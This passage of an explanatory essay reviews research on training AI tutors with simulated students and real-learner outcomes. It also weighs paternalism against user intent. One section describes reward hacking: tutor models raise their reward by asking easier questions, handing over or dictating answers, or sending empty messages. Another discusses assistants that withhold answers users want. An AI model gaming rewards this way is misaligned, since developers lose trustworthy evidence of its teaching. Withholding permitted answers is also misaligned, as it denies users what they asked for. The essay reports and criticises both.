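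The simulated student is also unusually cooperative, because it is told that it should work with the teacher and that it will be tested. Many of the pupils who used Khanmigo, by contrast, sent "idk" or asked for the answer. The simulated student also can't get bored or forget its notes by the following week, and Macina and colleagues acknowledge that it has neither human emotions nor human limits on working memory.

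Other developers instruct a model to act like a student. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations between human tutors and middle school students on Eedi. The researchers gave models each conversation up to a certain point and compared the next message each model wrote with the student's real one. Their basic instructions to the models were almost the same as those Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used.

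| Simulated student | Did the same kind of thing as the real one | Was right or wrong when the real one was | Made the same error when the real one made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with basic instructions | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of how the real student behaved | 51% | 68% | 19% |
| Small Llama model trained on real conversations | 68% | 58% | 5% |

GPT-4.1 almost never made the student's actual error. Even when given a summary of the conversation it was supposed to predict, it did so only 19% of the time. The instructed models also gave correct answers too often and wrote too much. Real students wrote about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 wrote about 11 even after seeing an example conversation. The trained Llama model sounded more like a student, but it wrote only about two words per message and responded in much the same way whichever student it played.

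This test is demanding, because a real student might not repeat an error either, and the best possible score is unknown. It also used a different model from the one in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' training, so it casts doubt on their instructions more than on their particular simulated student. Still, a simulated student that rarely makes real students' errors gives a tutor little practice in correcting them. Li and colleagues cite a similar finding that telling models to perform worse on exam questions could lower their scores without reliably reproducing learners' mistakes.

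Simulated students can also change during a conversation for reasons unrelated to teaching, and a tutor would get credit for these changes. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) gives the example of a simulated student with severe ADHD symptoms who gradually becomes more focused and compliant because the model's earlier training favours such replies. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar drift from novice to expert.

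### Simulated students based on real people

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated students more realistic by training one for each of 60 real chess players, English learners and maths students. They first trained a model on many people's records, then adjusted it to each person's. They tested whether each simulated student gave the same answers as the real person and whether it corrected a mistake after guidance from a tutor.

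In chess, the trained models predicted the player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating the same player. After guidance, they switched to the correct move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. In maths, they chose the same answer as the student 64% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4, and corrected 92% of their mistakes after guidance.

Yang and colleagues checked the models' new answers against the correct answers, not against what the real people did next, so the figures for correcting mistakes don't show that the models react like people. In chess and maths, the real people never saw the guidance, because a language model wrote it afterwards. A simulated student that corrects 92% of its mistakes may be too easy to teach. In the UK trial, only 65% of students solved a question on their second try after reading a hint about their mistake, though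 the questions and the help were different.

Yang and colleagues also used a simulated chess player to train a tutor. Eight competitive players found no misleading errors in 90.5% of this tutor's replies, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 75.7% for a tutor with neither kind of training. They also rated its guidance and personalisation higher. But its reward had two parts that the other rewards lacked, one for following the intended teaching style and one that penalised wrong descriptions of the board, and these could account for much of the difference.

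### How a tutor can exploit a simulated student

Training can find ways to raise the reward without better teaching. Researchers have noticed several of them.

| What the tutor does | Why the reward rises | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Asks an easier question | The student is more likely to answer correctly | A separate rating of the teaching |
| States the answer or splits it into trivial steps | The student copies it in a test on the same problem | A penalty for solution handover |
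| Tells the student the answer and has them repeat it | The student's copy stays visible when the tutor's words are hidden | A check that rejects dictated replies |
| Sends messages with no content | The student improves through its own attempts | A check that the tutor engaged with the problem |

While developing EDUARDO, Macina and colleagues found the last two by reading conversations and having another judge estimate how much work the student had done independently.

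Other tricks would be harder to notice because they look like good teaching. Language models often solve problems better when they write out their reasoning, so a tutor that keeps asking for justification might raise a simulated student's score even if the tutor never finds the student's mistake. Asking for justification may well help real students too, since people also learn by explaining things. But the reward doesn't measure whether it does, and another habit that helps language models might be useless to people.

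Adak and colleagues also warn that simulated students and judges may be biased towards the same kind of tutoring, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that it works. Macina and colleagues reduced this risk by testing EDUARDO with a different student and a different judge from those used in training, though both were still language models. They also suggest training with varied simulated students, which would make it harder for a tutor to succeed by exploiting one student's quirks.

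How realistic a simulated student must be depends on its purpose. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulated students as a promising way for new teachers to practise without their mistakes harming anyone. Unrealistic replies matter less in that setting because a teacher can ignore them, whereas a tutoring model can't and may learn from thousands of them during training.

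### No learning gains in people yet

None of these studies tested whether its tutor raises real learners' scores. In two of them, people judged the tutors' replies. Students predicted which replies would lead to correct answers, and chess players rated the guidance, but both groups were estimating what would help someone else. A reward based on learning was meant to replace such estimates.

Developers could at least check whether real and simulated students benefit from the same help. In the UK trial, students did better with human tutors than with written hints, but this advantage shrank sharply once they moved to the next topic. If simulated students kept the full advantage on the next topic, training would reward tutoring models for a benefit that real students mostly didn't get.

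## Training on real learners' results and respecting what users ask for

Developers could avoid the weaknesses of simulated students by rewarding an assistant for what real people can do after using it. In the medical example, the assistant would earn a reward if the user later worked out 17% for the new case. These results would capture what ratings miss, but they are hard to collect, and rewarding them treats every user as a student.

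### Late, noisy and missing results

Results from a delayed test may arrive only after the developer has replaced the model, and a quick question at the end of a chat is weaker evidence of learning.

One person's result is also weak evidence about an explanation. Suppose people have a 60% chance of solving the new case after the reply that corrects their mistake, and a 50% chance after the reply with the formula. If one person reads each reply, only the reader of the better reply will solve the case 30% of the time, and only the reader of the worse one 20% of the time. A developer who left out the ties and turned the other results into training pairs would label 40% of the pairs the wrong way round. But these errors are random, so unlike raters' shared biases, they would cancel out over many users.

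Most conversations end without any result. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied an AI tutor for Dutch high school students, who did exercises after only about one conversation in five. The students who did exercises may have been more motivated, so a tutor trained only on their results might suit them better than other students.

It is also hard to tell which replies helped. If a tutor sends the medical user ten messages, perhaps only the question about what the 99% means helps. A reward for the whole conversation goes to all ten messages, including any that confused the user. Training can separate the useful messages from the others, but only after many conversations.

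According to Adak and colleagues, rewards for individual replies are easy for a model to learn from but also easy to exploit, while rewards for later results track students' learning more closely but are noisier. One compromise is to continue a conversation many times from the same reply and see how it usually ends. A real user can continue it only once, so this method again requires simulated students.

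### Adapting practice problems

Another way to avoid these problems is to adapt to what students do during practice, and use an exam only to check whether this worked. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned some students to get practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, while software chose the difficulty of each problem for the others.

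Basic knowledge tracing would have worked badly here. Students rarely get a program right on the first try, often because of a small slip in the code, so the software would have concluded that nobody had mastered anything. Chung and colleagues instead estimated how well each student performed at the start, how well they could perform with enough practice, and how quickly they improved. The software worked in four steps:

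1. It made a first guess about the student from a survey and their work in earlier modules, using patterns from a pilot study.
2. After each problem, a language model estimated how many serious attempts the student had needed and rated their conversation with the chatbot. Asking what a piece of code meant was a better sign than asking for the answer.
3. The software used this evidence to update the probabilities of many possible descriptions of the student.
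4. It simulated many sequences of future problems, found the one with the best predicted performance, and gave the student the first problem in it.

At the end of the course, students took a written exam without digital devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with adaptive practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average student above about 56% of the other group. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

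Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with adaptive practice spent longer on the platform and made more attempts. This extra engagement statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain in exam scores. However, the researchers didn't randomise engagement, so something else may have increased both.

The trial is good evidence that adaptive practice can improve learning, because the two groups differed only in how the software chose their problems. But the adaptive group got harder problems on average, so a harder fixed sequence might have helped some of those students too. Chung and colleagues think difficulty is unlikely to explain the result, but their evidence about difficulty comes from a pilot with only 28 students.

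The software was rewarded for high predicted performance, not for exam scores. The predictions came from a model of learning that the researchers had tuned on pilot data. The software adapted the problems but not the chatbot's explanations. A developer could use similar methods to choose between explanations, but would first need a model of how each explanation changes what a student knows.

### Choosing a tutor's instructions

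Chang and colleagues came closer to training the explanations themselves. They wrote 20 sets of instructions for an AI tutor and trained software to choose one for each conversation. With the "Feynman" instructions, for example, the student teaches the topic to the AI, while with the "Coach" instructions, the AI gives praise and step-by-step guidance. The software was given the subject and topic but no information about the student.

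The training optimised a score from GPT-5-mini, which checked each conversation for 14 features, such as whether the tutor gave suitable support and whether the student showed understanding. Features that correlated more strongly with human-labelled learning outcomes counted for more. The score was therefore meant to stand in for learning, but it was an LLM's assessment of the conversation, not a direct measure of learning or of the better student engagement promised in the paper's subtitle.

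The researchers first trained the software on simulated students, which led it to favour the Feynman instructions. After they updated it with real conversations in March and April 2026, it switched to Coach. This suggests that even a modest amount of real data can correct what the software learned in simulation. But the evidence that Coach worked better is a higher score from the same judge. Because Coach requires the tutor to begin every reply with praise or an acknowledgement, the tutor may have become more pleasant without teaching more.

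Overall, the trained software scored 0.565 with real students, compared with 0.569 for the platform's usual instructions. Students went on to exercises after 19.1% of conversations when the software used the instructions it ranked highest, and after 19.6% with the usual ones. The figure was 28.1% when the software tried a wider range of instructions, but this increase was not statistically significant. Going on to exercises is a sign of engagement, but students can do it without having learned anything.

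Chang and colleagues also compared conversations by the same student. Students got 76% of exercises right after conversations with above-average scores and 70% after the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The live test covered only 656 conversations, far fewer than EDUARDO's training used in a single run.

### Asking users after they have seen the result

Developers could keep asking users for their preferences, but only after users know how things turned out. The earlier experiment with shopping advice simulated this delay, and the advice became more useful. For explanations, the user could try the case where 1 person in 100 is ill, find out that the answer is 17%, and then rate the reply.

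A user who had just answered 99% again would have good reason to doubt even a polished explanation. But the retirement experiment suggests that late ratings can miss a lot too. Its participants knew how well they had done when they gave their opinions, but not how well they would have done with a different explanation.

If the developer already has the test result, the rating adds little information about learning. It can still show that an explanation was insulting or tedious, which is one reason SMART combined students' opinions with learning records.

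### Teachers' judgements as a substitute

Teachers can judge an explanation immediately, and experienced ones know where students usually get confused. The tutors who checked LearnLM's drafts in the UK trial made such judgements as part of their work. Whenever a tutor rewrote a draft, the draft and the rewrite gave a worse and a better reply to the same student, which is the kind of pair that preference training needs. The tutors could also see when a student was losing patience, which a rater who sees only one reply could easily miss.

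In *PERSA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to comment on students' programs in the style of a particular professor. They first trained the models to imitate the professor's comments, then used preference training to reward comments that a reward model scored as closer to what the professor would write. A program that recognises the professor's style scored one Llama model's comments at 34.8% before training, 82% after imitation training and 96.2% after the full procedure.

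In one study, 32 instructors and students preferred PERSA's feedback to the untrained model's by 92% to 8%. In a separate breakdown for 12 instructors, the preference was 83.6% to 1.8%, with the rest ties. Twenty students also rated PERSA's feedback about 4.3 out of 5 on average for clarity, helpfulness and trust. But nobody tested whether students wrote better programs afterwards, so these results are evidence only of perceived helpfulness.

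One example shows how the preferred feedback could teach less. A student's program looked up positions in a list before reading the list in. The untrained model vaguely suggested checking how the program handled input. PERSA praised the student's progress, identified the mistake, told the student to read the list first, and suggested test cases. PERSA's feedback is clearly more useful for fixing the program, but the student only has to move a line of code. A student who had to find the mistake alone might get better at finding the next one, but might also give up.

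Imitating one professor is also a narrow goal. On new programs, the trained Gemma model's wording overlapped almost completely with the professor's (98 out of 100), which suggests the comments followed a template. A model that copies a teacher this closely may also copy the teacher's wrong assumptions about learners. The high school teachers who expected story problems to be hardest, for instance, would probably have preferred explanations that started with equations.

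### Users who want an answer

When a student in Taipei asked for the answer to a programming problem, the chatbot asked what they had tried first. That is reasonable in a course taken to earn a certificate, but it would infuriate someone with a deadline at work, or someone who has just had a positive medical test and wants to know how worried to be.

People regularly use expert knowledge without acquiring it. A patient can follow a pharmacist's advice without studying pharmacology, and an assistant that insisted on teaching the patient would put its developer's priorities above theirs. This is paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Most ChatGPT messages aren't requests for tutoring or teaching, so acting like a tutor would often be inappropriate.

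A user may read that the chance of being ill is 2%, feel relieved and ignore the follow-up question, leaving the developer with no evidence of learning. If a reward for learning counts that conversation as a failure, it would push the assistant to make such users work for their answer.

The objection is much stronger against withholding answers than against explaining them better. Both replies in the medical example give the user the 2% figure, and the one that uses counts of people takes the user no more effort than the one that uses the formula. Learning and convenience conflict mainly when people have to do some of the work themselves.

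Even then, a request made in the moment may not match what someone wants overall. Many of the Turkish students who copied answers from GPT Base presumably also wanted to do well in the exam, so a tutor that refused to give them the answer could have been serving that goal. But an assistant that guesses at what people "really" want can use the same argument to override almost any request.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

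*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's policy, accepts reliance on its Claude models that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

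Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider the goals behind a request without assuming too much about them, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They warn against technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, but they call paternalism disrespectful.

The medical user is a harder case than the person who wants code. They haven't asked for a lesson, but on reflection they would probably want to know that they had misunderstood the 99%. It is also hard to train on what users would want on reflection, because raters report what they prefer now, and someone who wrongly thinks they have understood has no reason to reconsider.

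In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its policy, the Model Spec, around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and the Spec now includes defaults on supporting this. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, so a user who clearly wants only an answer should presumably get one.

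According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can depend more on what users prefer. This could conflict with the new support for understanding, because a user may prefer the polished reply with the formula but understand the other one better.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the revised version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

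### Asking, inferring and letting the user choose

To respect people's goals, an assistant has to find out what they are. Study modes leave this to the user, who turns the mode on to get guidance and otherwise gets ordinary answers. The assistant could also ask, or guess from the conversation.

| Approach | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the user wants an answer or help working it out | The user states the goal directly | Everyone has to deal with an extra question |
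| Infer the goal from the request and earlier conversations | The user doesn't have to do anything | Some people get an unwanted lesson, and others miss one they wanted |
| Let the user turn on a study mode | The user has agreed to be taught | People have to know about the mode, turn it on and keep using it |

With a study mode, developers could also reward learning in that mode, where people expect questions and may agree to take a test, and reward accurate and convenient answers everywhere else. But much learning happens outside study mode. Someone with a worrying medical test result is unlikely to turn it on before asking what the result means.

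Many people also leave settings unchanged, as nearly all the instructors in the Maryland trial did. Schools can choose for their students, as they do when they adopt a tutor like Khanmigo. This protects students from the temptation to copy, but it takes the choice away from them, and they can still respond with "idk".

Asking users whether they want to learn avoids guesswork but delays people who are in a hurry. If one user in ten wants to learn, the other nine have to answer a question that doesn't help them. People may also change their minds during the conversation. The students who wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking for explanations might well have agreed ten minutes earlier to be taught.

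Inferring a user's goal has the same base-rate problem as the medical test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users want to learn, and the assistant correctly recognises 90 of them. If it also mistakes 10% of the other 900 for learners, it gives 90 more people a lesson they didn't ask for. Half of the people who get a lesson don't want one, even though the assistant judges 90% of users correctly.

Earlier conversations could make these guesses more accurate, but users may not want the assistant to use them. Developers can also notice an unwanted lesson more easily than a missing one. People who get an unwanted lesson can complain or give it a low rating, while people who would have benefited from a lesson may leave satisfied without one. An assistant trained on these ratings would therefore tend to give answers even to some people who wanted to learn.
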